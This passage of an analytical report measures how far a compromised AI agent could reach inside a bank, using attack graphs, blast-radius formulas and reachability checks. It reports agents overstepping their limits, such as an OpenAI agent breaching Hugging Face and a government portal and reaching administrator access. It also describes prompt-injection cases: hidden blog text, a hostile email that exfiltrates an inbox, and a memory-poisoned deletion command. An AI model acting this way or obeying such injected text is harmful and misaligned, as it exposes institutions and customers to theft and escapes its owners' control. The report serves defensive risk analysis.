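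Insurance Journal (2025) reported that C&M blamed the fraudulent use of client credentials and said its critical systems were intact. If so, the systems worked correctly and carried out the thieves' instructions because the logins were genuine. The money was difficult to recover. ZachXBT, an investigator who traces cryptocurrency, estimated that the thieves had already converted $30 million to $40 million into digital currencies, according to CryptoSlate's *Hackers steal $140M from Brazilian central bank reserve accounts via partner breach*.

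The central bank ordered C&M to cut off institutions' access and allowed it to restore service two days later. According to Apura Cyber Intelligence (2025), the incident disrupted Pix at almost 300 institutions that connected through the firm. That is about fifty times as many as the six known to have lost money. BMP, one of the six, said that no customer had lost funds and that it had enough collateral to cover the whole amount.

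An AI agent that held the same client credentials would have given the thieves the same access. The theft shows how far such an event can go once somebody has the right login, and that containing it can hurt many institutions the thieves never touched. It does not show that agents make such an event more likely.

### Attacks on South Korean banks, September and October 2026

AI agents carried out part of the work in attacks on South Korean banks, but the agents belonged to the attacker. The US security firm CrowdStrike described the campaign on October 7, 2026. According to The Business Times' *China-based suspect in South Korea bank hacks used AI, Claude tools* (2026), the attacker used Artex, an open-source agent that looks for weaknesses in networks, and Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. At least nine South Korean banks had disclosed attacks or been named as targets in local media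 reports since late September.

The attacker entered a service that brokers use to check on loan applications at one bank and a system that supports employees' mobile work at another, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Deployed AI in Campaign Against South Korean Banks* (2026). Shinhan Bank reported that the breach exposed about 25,000 customers, Yegaram Savings Bank 40,000 people, and Kookmin Bank 119 customers. The campaign lasted from late September to early October. CrowdStrike had not confirmed the total number of organisations affected, and the attacker's identity was also unconfirmed in The Korea Times's *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026).

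The reports describe one attacker who found weaknesses in separate systems, using software that made it practical to try many banks quickly. None mentions a credential shared by the banks, movement from one bank to another, or an AI agent belonging to a bank.

In a similar campaign earlier, in September 2025, hackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, some of them financial institutions. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work. Only a few of the attempts succeeded, according to Fox Business' *Chinese hackers weaponize Anthropic's AI in first autonomous cyberattack targeting global organizations*. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group, and China's embassy called this unfounded.

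Such cases do not prove that banks' AI agents are dangerous, although people often cite them as proof. A bank with no agents could have suffered the South Korean attacks, and the main defence is to find and fix weaknesses before attackers do. A bank's own agents can add to the risk once an attacker is inside. Claude Code collected credentials in the 2025 campaign, and a login shared by several of a bank's agents would be an obvious one to look for. The attacker could also move quickly, since the agents in the OpenAI case went from one foothold to administrator access in less than a day.

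### What may have gone unreported

Companies sometimes disclose an incident without its most important detail. Salesloft's first notice, on August 20, 2025, asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce but did not mention the token theft, as Krebs on Security (2025) pointed out. Google disclosed the theft six days later, and two days after that warned that the intruder had also taken tokens for systems other than Salesforce. In September, only 22 companies had confirmed that the theft affected them, according to The Hacker News (2025), compared with the estimate of up to 700. Some of the 700 may have lost little or nothing, but the gap is too wide for public confirmations to be a good count of victims.

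Governments can also be slow to disclose breaches. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health statistics portal in June 2026, but Australia did not make this public until September.

An agent's owner may also not know what the agent has done. On July 17, 2026, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, after an unrelated alert, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored. Until then, Hugging Face had been investigating an unknown attacker.

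Banks could have the same difficulty. According to the Hindustan Times, they are still studying how to detect an agent that starts using a human employee's credentials. If an agent did this today, the bank might record it as an employee's mistake or ordinary password theft. In October US regulators were asking banks whether they could clearly track and audit their agents' decisions, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). The sources' assurance that no bank has had such an incident depends on the banks' ability to recognise one.

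A cascade that moved large sums or stopped payments at several banks would be very hard to hide. The Brazilian press reported the C&M theft the day after it happened. The lack of public reports is therefore good evidence that nothing on that scale has come from banks' own agents. It is weak evidence against smaller incidents, such as an agent reading records through another agent's login and leaving a log entry that looks normal.

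## How do attack graphs measure what one compromised agent can reach?

No bank has reported a cascade, so banks cannot estimate their exposure from past ones, but they can work out where an intruder could go from each agent. Security teams do this for ordinary networks with an attack graph, which shows the steps an intruder could take from one identity or system to another. A system is reachable if some path in the graph leads to it from the intruder's starting point. The blast radius of that starting point is the total value of everything reachable from it.

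### Where attack graphs come from

Phillips and Swiler proposed a graph-based analysis of network weaknesses in 1998, and in 2002 Sheyner, Wing and colleagues published a method for generating attack graphs automatically. Some attack graphs have a node for every possible state of the whole network, which soon becomes unmanageable. A network described by 30 yes-or-no facts, such as "this account can open that database", has more than a billion possible states. If each fact has its own node instead, 30 facts need only 30 nodes and the steps that connect them.

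MulVAL, a program that Ou, Govindavajhala and Appel presented in 2005, builds graphs of this compact type. It takes facts about the network and rules about what follows from them. For example, one rule lets a user write to a file if the user owns it and the file's owner has write permission. MulVAL applies the rules to the facts, adds whatever follows, and repeats until nothing new appears. The chain of rules behind each result is an attack path. The calculation never removes a fact, so it overstates an intruder's reach if staff cancel a key halfway through the attack.

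### Drawing the graph for a bank's agents

The nodes of the attack graph are the bank's agents, credentials, tool servers, secret stores and systems. An edge runs from one node to another if control of the first gives control of the second. For example, an edge runs from the reconciliation agent to the shared "payment inquiries" account, because the agent can make the tool server use that account. Further edges run from the account to the payments database and the sanctions-screening records. If the account can also edit the tool descriptions on the server, an edge runs from the account to each agent that reads them.

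Many edges in an attack graph involve no stolen secret. Huang and colleagues found that many tool servers reuse one stored authorization for every caller. The graph needs an edge from every agent that can call such a server to every system the server can access, even if the agent never holds a token.

A useful graph also has separate nodes for different levels of access to the same system. Read access to a ledger lets an intruder copy balances, while posting access lets him change them. Read access can still matter a great deal. In the database experiment by Kaya and colleagues, an agent obtained the administrator's password just by reading one table.

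Once the graph exists, a search starts from one compromised agent, collects everything the agent's edges lead to, then everything those nodes lead to, and stops when a round adds nothing. The bank repeats this for each agent. It then weights each system by the harm its loss would do and adds up the weights of the systems each agent can reach.

### Steps that need two things at once

An intruder sometimes needs two things for one step, such as an agent that can request a payment and another that can approve it. Attack graphs represent this with an AND node, which the intruder passes only after reaching every node that leads into it. In MulVAL, a rule likewise applies only when all its conditions hold. If several rules lead to the same result, any one of them is enough.

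*AuthorityLens* (Chen, Jing and colleagues, 2026) handles such steps by finding the smallest groups of participants that can bring about a given outcome. In its example, a bank compensates a client. If the case handler can pay directly, an intruder needs to compromise only the handler. If the handler can only request the payment and a separate reviewer can only approve it, the intruder needs both. A plain reachability test gives the same answer for both designs because the payment is possible in either.

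The same team applied this to coding agents, using a list of 599 outcomes such as reading a credentials file. When OpenAI's Codex had to ask the user for approval, 597 of the outcomes were possible, and 279 of those needed the user as well as the agent. In its full-access setting, the agent alone could bring about all 599. A graph without AND nodes would make the two settings look nearly identical.

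An approval step belongs in the graph as an AND node only if something enforces it. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) separates three powers in a payment task: sending messages to other agents, approving the payment, and asking the payment tool to act. A step is guarded if the tool itself checks a proof of approval before it pays. If the tool doesn't check, an intruder who controls the requesting agent can trigger the payment without approval, whatever the bank's procedures require.

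A shared credential can also defeat an AND node. If the requesting agent and the approving agent use the same service account, an intruder who compromises either agent can both request and approve the step.

### The blast-radius formula

Taipale and Lainio turn the reachable sets into one number. For each point where a compromise could begin, they multiply the probability of compromise by the total weight reachable from that point, and then add up the results:

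measure = Σₓ p(x) × W(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that an intruder compromises point x during a chosen period, such as the time between key changes, and W(x) is the total weight of the services reachable from x. They call the whole sum the credential blast radius, although the term more often means W(x) for a single point. The points include credential issuers, so a server that issues tokens for ten services counts as one point that can reach all ten.

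Their full model is a tree in which each service gets its credentials from exactly one parent. It has no AND nodes, and the paper says that credentials needing several parents would require a more general graph. Agents that share accounts and servers rarely form a tree, so the following example uses only the sum from that model.

### Six agents and six services

Suppose a bank runs six agents and gives its services these weights: customer records 3, payments queue 5, ledger 5, document store 1, fraud alerts 2 and settlement gateway 10. The weights are invented and show relative importance, not monetary value. Each agent has a 0.01 probability of compromise over the period. With separate credentials, each agent reaches only its own service, except that the alerts agent also reads customer records and the gateway agent also reaches the ledger.

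| Agent | Reach with separate credentials | Reach if the document and gateway agents share a tool server | Reach with one shared credential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 1 | 16 | 26 |
| Records | 3 | 3 | 26 |
| Alerts | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Queue | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Ledger | 5 | 5 | 26 |
| Gateway | 15 | 16 | 26 |
| Total | 34 | 50 | 156 |
| Measure (total × 0.01) | 0.34 | 0.50 | 1.56 |

With one shared credential, every agent can reach all 26 points of weight. Separate credentials cut the measure by 78%, from 1.56 to 0.34. Of that remainder, the gateway and the ledger contribute 0.10 each. The ledger has half the gateway's weight but contributes as much because two agents can reach it. Customer records contribute 0.06, the queue 0.05, the alerts 0.02 and the document store 0.01.

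If the document agent and the gateway agent start using one tool server that holds both their tokens and does not distinguish between callers, the measure rises to 0.50. Nearly all of the increase comes from the document agent, whose reach goes from 1 to 16. A review of each agent's own permissions might miss this change, because neither agent has received a new credential. The change matters more if the document agent reads files from outside the bank, since it is then the agent most likely to receive hostile instructions.

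A compromise could also begin at the tool server. If an intruder has the same 0.01 chance of taking it over directly, and can then reach 16, the measure rises by 0.16 to 0.66. A bank that counts only agents as starting points would miss about a quarter of the total.

An AND node lowers the measure in this example only if the agents have separate credentials. Suppose the gateway releases money only if the queue agent requests it and the gateway agent approves it. No single agent can then reach the gateway, and the measure with separate credentials and no shared server falls from 0.34 to 0.24. An intruder could still compromise both agents, but if the two compromises are independent, the chance is one in 10,000, which adds only 0.001 to the expected loss. With one shared credential, any of the six agents could use the account both to request and to approve, so the measure stays at 1.56.

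### Putting probabilities on the steps

The formula above treats only the initial compromise as uncertain and counts everything reachable from a compromised agent as lost. In *Measuring Ransomware Lateral Movement Susceptibility via Privilege-Weighted Adjacency Matrix Exponentiation*, Tyagi and Murugesan (2025) instead assume that the intruder has already entered at some machine and assign a probability to each later step.

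The method uses two matrices, each with a row for every starting machine and a column for every target. One records whether a direct connection exists. The other gives the probability that an intruder can use the connection to move on, which is high for remote-control services and low for a database port. The first step counts as certain, and each later step multiplies the probability. If two routes with probabilities a and b lead to the same target, the combined probability is 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). The calculation repeats until it reaches a chosen number of steps or the results stop changing.

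In a small example, a web server connects to an application server, which connects back to it and to a database. An intruder who starts at the web server reaches the application server with certainty and the database with probability 0.3. An intruder who starts at the application server reaches both other machines with certainty, and one who starts at the database reaches neither. The average probability over all ordered pairs of different machines is 0.55. Counting the starting machine as compromised raises the average to 0.70, which means an average attack would compromise 70% of the network.

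These averages are useful for questions such as how easily ransomware would spread, where every machine matters about equally. They are less useful for a bank because the method doesn't weight systems by value. A link from the document agent to the fraud alerts would raise the averages as much as a link to the settlement gateway. The method also doesn't account for how likely an attack is to start at each agent, so an agent that reads strangers' invoices counts the same as one that reads nothing from outside.

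The rule for combining routes treats them as independent, which is a particular problem with shared credentials. Suppose three routes to the ledger each work with probability 0.5. The rule gives a combined probability of 0.875, but if all three depend on the same stolen credential, they succeed or fail together and the true probability is 0.5. Tyagi and Murugesan acknowledge the problem and suggest using the single most likely route in such cases, which gives a lower bound.

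The evidence for the matrix method is thin. Both researchers work for ColorTokens, a company that sells network segmentation, and their only field example is one company's network, where far more machines could reach each other by remote desktop than through a specialised database service. Their second worked example also departs from their own rule for the first step. It gives a 0.02 chance of reaching a database and a 0.9 chance of reaching a login server, where the rule gives 0.2 and 1, though the login server is still more likely to be reached.

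A bank could combine the two methods by multiplying the starting probability, the probability of the path and the weight. If the document agent had a 0.3 chance of getting the shared tool server to use the gateway token, the link would add 0.045 to the measure instead of 0.15.

### Graphs made for AI agents

Two research projects have adapted attack graphs to AI agents, but neither yet calculates the measure in the example. *ATAG* (Gandhi, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) extends MulVAL. The user lists which agents take outside input, which pass data to one another, what tools they have and which language model each runs on. The team also compiled a database of weaknesses in particular models, with 44 entries covering 37 model versions, drawn from three papers and the team's own attacks.

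Under one ATAG rule, an agent counts as open to prompt injection if it takes outside input, its model has a known weakness, and nothing screens the input. Under another, the next agent counts as exposed if it receives data from the first, its own model has a suitable weakness, and it can use the internet. ATAG multiplies each agent's number of connections by the success rate of the known attacks on its model to get a risk score, then multiplies the scores along a path to get the path's risk.

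The team tested ATAG on two small applications, a three-agent trip planner and an e-mail responder, both running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. In the trip planner, a request told the agents to rely on a particular blog, and hidden text on that blog steered the traveller to a dangerous location. In the e-mail responder, a hostile message made the agents search the inbox for confidential mail and send it to the attacker. MulVAL's graphs contained both attacks, which was almost guaranteed because the team had written rules for these two kinds of attack. The test shows that such rules can describe an attack through several agents, but it gives little reason to expect ATAG to find attacks its rules don't cover.

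ATAG also has no facts for credentials or identities. If three agents shared the "payment inquiries" account but exchanged no data, its graph would show no connection between them. MulVAL allows users to add rules, so a bank could model credentials and identities itself.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents*, developed Agent-BOM, named after the bill of materials that lists a product's parts. One layer of its graph holds what an agent has available, such as its model, instructions, tools and long-term memory. The other holds what happened in a particular run, including the input and the agent's goal, reasoning, decisions and actions. Edges record relationships, such as an action using a tool or one agent delegating a task to another. Labels on the nodes and edges record where content came from, whether a message was authenticated and what the agent had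 permission to do.

An investigator starts from a suspicious node, follows the edges backward to find the source and forward to find the damage, and then checks the labels against a rule. The team tested this on four staged attacks against the personal agent OpenClaw, running on GPT-5. In one, the attacker disguised a command to delete the agent's working directory as a maintenance rule, and the agent saved it to long-term memory. In a later session, the agent retrieved the rule and deleted the directory. The graph linked the deletion to the original message.

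Agent-BOM covers identity and permissions, which ATAG leaves out, but it reconstructs an attack path after the event. It gives no probabilities or weights, and the test produced no accuracy figures. It would be more useful for identifying which of three agents misused a shared account than for estimating in advance what the account exposes.

### Missing edges

A reachability calculation can only find paths that are in the graph. Suppose the bank in the example has forgotten an old connector whose stored key opens both the gateway and the ledger, and the records agent can read that key. The agent's true reach is then 18, not the calculated 3, and the true measure with separate credentials is 0.49, not 0.34. The calculation would not reveal the error. The graph also goes out of date when an agent gains a new tool while running.

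Automated attack graphs can look complete and still omit about half of the weaknesses that matter. In *Automating Attack Graph Construction for Agentic Pentesting*, Stevanovic and Wachter (2026) fed the output of three security scanners into MulVAL for 54 web-security exercises with known solutions, and used a language model to help write the rules. Every exercise produced a graph with a complete path to the attacker's goal. On average, though, the paths covered only 53.7% of the weaknesses needed to solve the exercise, and 83.9% of the paths were unrelated to those weaknesses.

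These exercises involved websites, and a bank's list of its own service accounts may well be more accurate than a scanner's guess at another organisation's. The list could still understate the risk, because the items it misses are likely to be the ones nobody manages, such as forgotten accounts and keys left in files. Li and colleagues warn that their graph may also understate the risk if the software's records of agents' behaviour leave out memory access or messages between agents.

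### Guessed probabilities

The probabilities are the weakest input. Taipale and Lainio say that their model does not estimate them, and no bank has enough incidents to estimate them. Changing them all by the same factor has little effect on comparisons. If every agent in the example had a probability of 0.02 instead of 0.01, all three measures would double and their order would stay the same.

Errors matter more when they differ between agents. Suppose the document agent's true probability is 0.05, because it reads text from strangers. The measure then rises from 0.34 to only 0.38 with separate credentials, but from 0.50 to 1.14 with the shared tool server. The server looked like a moderate problem under the original guess, but it now triples the exposure compared with separate credentials, and a bank might decide quite differently about it.

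A risk score can look precise even when its inputs are guesses. In *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026) multiply five factors, including frequency, reachability and severity, and divide by the strength of the controls. For an agent that processes loan documents, they calculate a risk score of 966,412, and a simulation gave an average of 954,231. The inputs were default values, and the researchers say that the scores are only for comparison and do not correspond to money. The close agreement between the two figures shows that the arithmetic is consistent, but it is not evidence of how likely a loan agent is to fail.

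Taipale and Lainio recommend solving several plausible scenarios when the inputs are uncertain. In the six-agent example, separate credentials are better than the shared one under any set of probabilities, because no agent reaches more with its own credential. Whether the extra tool server is tolerable depends almost entirely on the guess about the document agent.

### Double counting

The formula counts a service once for every compromised point that can reach it, although a bank can lose a service such as the ledger only once. Taipale and Lainio give an exact version that multiplies each service's weight by the probability that at least one of the points that reach it is compromised. If the six compromises are independent, the exact figure for the shared credential is 26 × (1 − 0.99⁶), or 1.52, compared with 1.56 from the original formula. For separate credentials, both versions round to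 0.34.

The gap between the simple and exact formulas grows with the probabilities. At 0.1 per agent, the simple formula gives 15.6 for the shared credential and the exact one gives 12.2. At 0.2, the simple formula gives 31.2, more than the 26 points the bank could lose in total. The simple formula's result is never too low, however the compromises are related, so it works as a cautious estimate when the probabilities are small. It also tends to rank designs correctly. In tests on service networks derived from public traces, a related shortcut that double-counts the reach of shared issuers picked the best design in 11 of 12 comparisons, and the worst miss was 5.86%.

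When agents are compromised together, the expected loss can fall even as the chance of losing everything rises. Suppose all six agents run on the same model, and one hostile text has a 0.01 chance of compromising all of them and no chance of compromising only some. With separate credentials, the exact expected loss is then 0.26 rather than 0.34, because services that several agents can reach are counted only once. But the bank now has a one in 100 chance of losing all six services. If the compromises were independent, losing all six would require at least four particular agents to be compromised, with a chance of about one in 100 million. A bank therefore needs to know the probability of the worst outcomes as well as the expected loss.

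### Steps that depend on persuading a model

Whether a key opens a system is fixed, but a request from one agent to another may succeed or fail. Taipale and Lainio count only routes that use credentials, so their measure leaves out cases where a document agent persuades the gateway agent to make a payment. Nagaraj and Lee add a second graph for such requests, in which the receiving agent accepts a compromised agent's request with probability p.

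Nobody has a good estimate of p for a bank's agents, and it is unlikely to be one number. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues measured acceptance rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6 that ranged from 3% to at least 80%, depending on the question. If the document agent in the example could message the gateway agent but shared no server with it, those rates would put the measure anywhere between 0.34 and 0.46.

When an authorization check sits outside the model, an intruder must both persuade the agent and satisfy the check, so the graph represents this step as an AND node. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, studied a team of four agents in which a compromised agent with few permissions tries to influence one with more. They recorded whether the attack corrupted the targeted agent's judgment separately from whether the forbidden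 action went through. They found that an outside check can block the action even after the model's judgment has failed.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends keeping two graphs for this reason, one of who has delegated authority to whom and one of where each piece of text came from and where it can go. At each tool call, the system should use both to check that the agent has the authority and that the text behind the request is allowed to trigger its use. A bank with only the first graph would see that the gateway agent may release payments, but not that the agent can receive a stranger's document.

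Drawing the second graph requires no probabilities. Parisel (2026), in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI*, proposes an edge from one agent to another if the first can write something that the second reads. Agents that can message each other get edges in both directions, because even a reply can carry hostile text. To keep the graph manageable, Parisel drops edges between agents whose permissions are closer together in the company's structure than a threshold the security team chooses. Parisel contrasts the resulting graph, which shows where influence is possible, with an attack graph, whose edges rest on explicit conditions. The threshold could be a problem in a payments department, where the document agent and the gateway agent might be close enough for it to remove the edge between them.

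A simpler precaution is to run the calculation twice, once assuming no agent can be manipulated by another and once assuming every request between agents succeeds. If the document agent can message the gateway agent, the two runs give 0.34 and 0.49. The second figure is almost as high as the 0.50 for a shared tool server, even though the agents share no credential.

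## What happens to the measurement when agents gain new tools while running?

An attack graph shows the access that agents had when it was drawn. Many agents can gain more access afterwards, and a bank that relies on an old graph will then underestimate what a compromised agent can reach. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that the sequence of tool calls isn't fixed in advance, because the model chooses each call based on text that includes outside documents and other agents' messages. In many systems, the list of available tools can also change while the agent is running.

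### How access grows

An agent can find tools through a protocol such as MCP, under which the owner of a tool server can add tools at any time without changing anything at the bank. A new tool is also more likely than before to be able to modify things, not just read them. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) cites a count of about 177,000 public MCP tools in which the share that can modify things rose from 27% to 65% between November 2024 and February 2026.

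An agent that can write and run code can make its own tools. Those tools can use anything the machine they run on can reach, including any keys stored on it.

Agents or their users can also register new connectors. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents inside other applications, lists local code, plugins, protocol servers, packaged skills and sub-agents as possible sources of tools.

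An agent may receive a token from another agent for a subtask, and that access can remain valid after the subtask ends. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, calls this "lingering authority."

Finally, an agent may start another agent. A compromise could also begin in the new agent, which may start others.

The table applies each change separately to the six-agent example, with separate credentials. The measure for the whole bank starts at 0.34.

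| Change while running | Example | Reach before | Reach after | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a tool | The document agent finds a fraud-alerts tool on a server it already uses | 1 | 3 | 0.36 |
| Running code | The ledger agent's script uses a payments-queue key left on its machine | 5 | 10 | 0.39 |
| Registering a connector | The records agent adds a connector to the settlement gateway | 3 | 13 | 0.44 |
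| Receiving a token | The queue agent gets a token for customer records | 5 | 8 | 0.37 |
| Starting an agent | The records agent starts a copy of itself, with the same 0.01 probability of compromise | 0 | 3 | 0.37 |

### Yesterday's graph and the safe upper bound

The connector to the gateway has the largest effect. The records agent's reach was 3 in yesterday's graph, but its true reach is now 13. The bank-wide measure rises by almost a third, although no credential has leaked and no attack has occurred.

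Redrawing the graph every night would reduce how long it is wrong, but would not remove the error. Suppose the connector exists for only one hour a day. An intruder who already controls the records agent can wait for that hour, so the connector's short life gives little protection. To be safe, the bank's graph for a given day should include every connection that existed at any point that day. This overstates the exposure a little because it also counts paths that an intruder could not have used, such as a connector removed before the intruder arrived.

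Even that graph covers only the past. To cover the future, the bank could assume that the records agent might gain any connector. Its reach would then be 26, the weight of all six services, which can't be too low. But applying the same assumption to every agent makes the measure 1.56, the same as if all six shared one credential. The bound is safe but not very useful, because it is the same for careful and careless designs.

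The bound is more useful if the bank enforces a limit on what agents can gain. Suppose the gateway accepts calls only from the gateway agent, whatever connectors the others register. The other five can then reach at most 16 each, and the upper bound falls to 1.06. Most of the methods later in this section enforce such a limit, so that the bank can base its calculation on what an agent is allowed to gain instead of everything it might gain.

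### Why no general method gives the exact answer

Predicting exactly what each agent could gain would be better, but *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) showed that no method can do this for every system.

Their model is a table called an access matrix. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, and each column is an object, such as a file. Subjects are also objects, so they have columns too. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as "read" or "own". Commands change the table by first checking that certain cells contain certain rights, then carrying out basic operations. There are only six basic operations: enter a right, delete a right, create a subject, create an object, destroy a subject and destroy an object.

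In one of their examples, a user, Sam, creates two files, Code and Data, and so owns both. He then lets Joe execute Code and read Data. The table starts empty, and after these four commands Joe has two new rights. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell where it should not be. For a bank, the question might be whether the records agent could ever get the right to release money.

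The proof shows that an access matrix can imitate any computer. It uses the Turing machine, a simplified computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, by fixed rules. Each square becomes a subject, and the symbol on it becomes a right that the subject has over itself. Each subject owns the next one, which records the order of the squares. The subject for the square being read also has a right that represents the machine's current state.

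Each rule of the machine then becomes a command. For the rule "in state A, on reading 1, write 0, move left and go to state B", the command checks that the current subject has the rights A and 1, replaces them with 0, and gives the right B to the subject on its left. If the machine runs off the end of the tape, a command creates a new subject as the next square. One right means that the machine has stopped, and it can appear in the table only if the machine does stop.

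A method that always answered the safety question could therefore also be used to determine whether any given Turing machine ever stops. Turing's work in the 1930s implies that no method can do this for every machine, so no general method can answer the safety question either. Computer scientists call such a question undecidable.

The proof depends on the ability to create subjects and objects. Without it, the table has a fixed size. For example, six agents, six services and two rights, read and write, give 72 yes-or-no facts, so the number of possible tables is finite and the answer can in principle be computed. If rights also only accumulate, as in MulVAL, the calculation is quick, because it stops as soon as a round adds none of the 72 facts. An agent that registers connectors and starts other agents adds objects and subjects, so the bank's table no longer has a fixed size and these results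 don't apply.

### Cases that can be decided

Despite this result, a bank might still be able to prove that its own system is safe. Harrison and colleagues compare the result with a known one about the grammars that define programming languages. No program can tell for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people have proved that particular languages have unambiguous grammars.

Harrison and colleagues also found that a general method exists for systems in which each command carries out only one basic operation. In these systems, a long sequence of commands gives an intruder nothing that a short one would not, so a program can check all the short ones. The researchers admit that such systems are not very realistic. Even Sam's first step falls outside this class, because creating a file and becoming its owner takes two operations. The same is true when an agent registers a connector and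 gets the right to use it.

The take-grant model is more useful for agents. According to O'Reilly's *Foundational Results*, a chapter of a security textbook, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented it in the same year and showed that the safety question can be answered in time proportional to the size of the system. Minsky and Sandhu later explored the boundary between decidable and undecidable systems.

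The model is a graph with four rules. An agent with a "take" right over another can copy any right the other has. An agent with a "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own. An agent can also create a new node with any rights over that node, and it can give up rights. When every node is an agent that can act, an agent can obtain a right if a chain of take and grant rights, whichever way each one points, connects it to an agent that already has that right.

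Rights can pass between two agents in either direction, even if only one can grant rights to the other, because agents can create things. Suppose the gateway agent can grant rights to the records agent but not the reverse. The gateway agent creates a mailbox and lets the records agent put rights into it. The records agent puts in its access to customer records, and the gateway agent takes it out. Creating nodes such as the mailbox causes no difficulty here because a new node starts with no rights over anything that already exists.

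In the six-agent example, one such link between the records agent and the gateway agent lets each of them reach 18. The measure is then 0.52, a much tighter bound than 1.56. This bound assumes that the two agents cooperate fully, which is reasonable as a worst case because one compromised agent may be able to persuade another. But the rules cover only rights that pass between agents, not a tool that an agent finds on an outside server or a key that its code finds on a disk.

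A bank can also design its system to stay within a decidable case. *Right to History* (2026) describes software in which an agent can pass on only permissions it already has and only people can create agents, so the number of agents changes only when a person changes it. Delegation can still extend the recipient's reach. If the gateway agent lends its access to the records agent, the records agent's reach grows from 3 to 13, even though the gateway agent passed on only permissions it already had.

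### Agents that run code

The same problem is harder when agents can run code. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that runs an ordinary program on its input and then runs a harmful one if the first finishes. To predict whether the agent will do harm, a checker has to predict whether the ordinary program will finish, and no method can do that for every program.

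There is also a proof that every automatic checker is wrong about some agent. Given any checker, the proof constructs an agent that runs the checker on the agent's own description and then does the opposite of what the checker predicts. Filters have a related weakness, because infinitely many programs do exactly the same thing as a known harmful one, and no filter can recognise them all. With limits on memory, inputs and running time, prediction becomes possible in principle, but the problem is PSPACE-complete, and no known method for such problems is fast in every case.

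The proofs rule out an exact forecast for every possible agent, but the bank can still calculate an upper bound on an agent's risk. Shi and colleagues go further than the proofs when they conclude from a similar argument that nobody can put a number on that risk in advance. Whatever the records agent's code does, it cannot use a credential it can't get at or a network address that the bank has blocked. The bank can therefore draw an edge from any agent that runs code to everything its machine can reach, without analyzing the code. The more keys are stored on the machine, the looser the bound will be.

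### Two safe agents can be unsafe together

A bank can't always avoid recalculating everything by checking each agent or tool when it arrives. Spera (2026) shows why in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, using an example with only three capabilities.

The approval step from the previous section is an example. Releasing money requires both a request and an approval. The queue agent can request a payment and the gateway agent can approve it, so together they can release money, even though a check of either agent alone finds nothing wrong.

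The failure arises only at an AND node, a step that requires more than one condition. In a graph where each step has one condition, two agents together reach only what one or the other could reach alone. Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about such combinations for decades. Spera's contribution is to state the problem for AI agents and give a method for checking it.

New access can give one agent the rights both to request a payment and to approve it. With the approval step in place, the measure for the six agents was 0.24. If the gateway agent delegates its approval right to the queue agent to clear a backlog, the queue agent can do both. Its reach rises from 5 to 15, and the measure returns to 0.34, its value before the bank introduced the approval step. A check of the delegated token alone would find nothing wrong, because approving payments is a legitimate permission.

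The check is fast. Spera's method applies rules until nothing new appears, as MulVAL does, and the number of steps is proportional to n + m × k, where n is the number of capabilities, m the number of rules and k the largest number of conditions in one rule. For a bank with 1,000 capabilities and 5,000 rules of up to three conditions, that is about 16,000 steps, which a computer does in a fraction of a second. Repeating the check after adding a rule takes about as long, so a bank could recheck the whole system each time an agent registers a connector, and refuse the connector if it makes a forbidden capability reachable.

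Two of Spera's other results do not hold up. One concerns the smallest dangerous combinations of capabilities, those that become safe if any one member is removed. Spera claims that recognising such a combination is coNP-complete, which would make it very hard in general. But the fast method can do it with one run on the full set and one with each member left out, so a set of ten capabilities takes eleven runs. Listing all such combinations can still be hard, because there may be so many of them. If a forbidden action needs 20 things and there are two ways to get each, there are more than a million smallest combinations.

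The other is the claim that a new capability never adds more to an agent that already has others than to one without them, which Spera uses to justify a shortcut for choosing which capabilities to add. The three-capability example contradicts this, because approval adds one capability to an agent that has none but two to an agent that can already request payments. The main result does not depend on either claim.

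Spera examined 900 recorded sequences of tool calls from two public benchmarks and found steps that require several conditions at once (AND nodes) in 42.6% of them. The rate was 47.4% in the benchmark where a program identified these steps and 36.5% in the one with human-verified labels. The sequences are not from banks, and the overall figure shows only that AND nodes matter, not how often they lead to something dangerous.

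### What a snapshot misses

*Reachability, Not Observation* (Takashita, 2026) compares two ways of checking a trading application that an AI component should not be able to misuse. Takashita built the application, and its safety document listed things the AI must never do, such as place an order or change the user's numbers.

The original check searched the source code of the AI's entry file for a list of forbidden names, which had gone out of date without anyone noticing. One forbidden name, "place_order", appeared nowhere in the code, while the functions that placed and sold orders appeared 15 times and were not on the list.

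The new check uses a declared map of the dangerous functions, the points where untrusted input enters the program, and the dangerous functions each entry point may reach. A checker traces every chain of calls from each entry point and fails the program if any chain reaches a dangerous function not permitted for that entry point. It also fails the program if the code uses a destination missing from the map.

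Takashita planted eight holes in a copy of the application, including a direct call to the order function, a call under another name, a call through a helper function, and a write straight to the ledger file. The reachability check caught all eight, while the list of forbidden names caught two. Most of the holes the list missed involved one extra step or a changed name, which are ordinary changes for a programmer or an agent to make.

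The same person wrote the application, planted the holes and built the checker, so the perfect score is weak evidence of how the checker performs on other software. Takashita then ran it unchanged on a note-taking program with 38 entry points. It reported that three of them could reach something dangerous, when 11 could. The checker did not follow one kind of message between parts of the program and did not recognise some library names. After an afternoon's repairs, it found all 11 and caught two newly planted holes. A bank that runs such a check on a new system should expect the first count to be too low.

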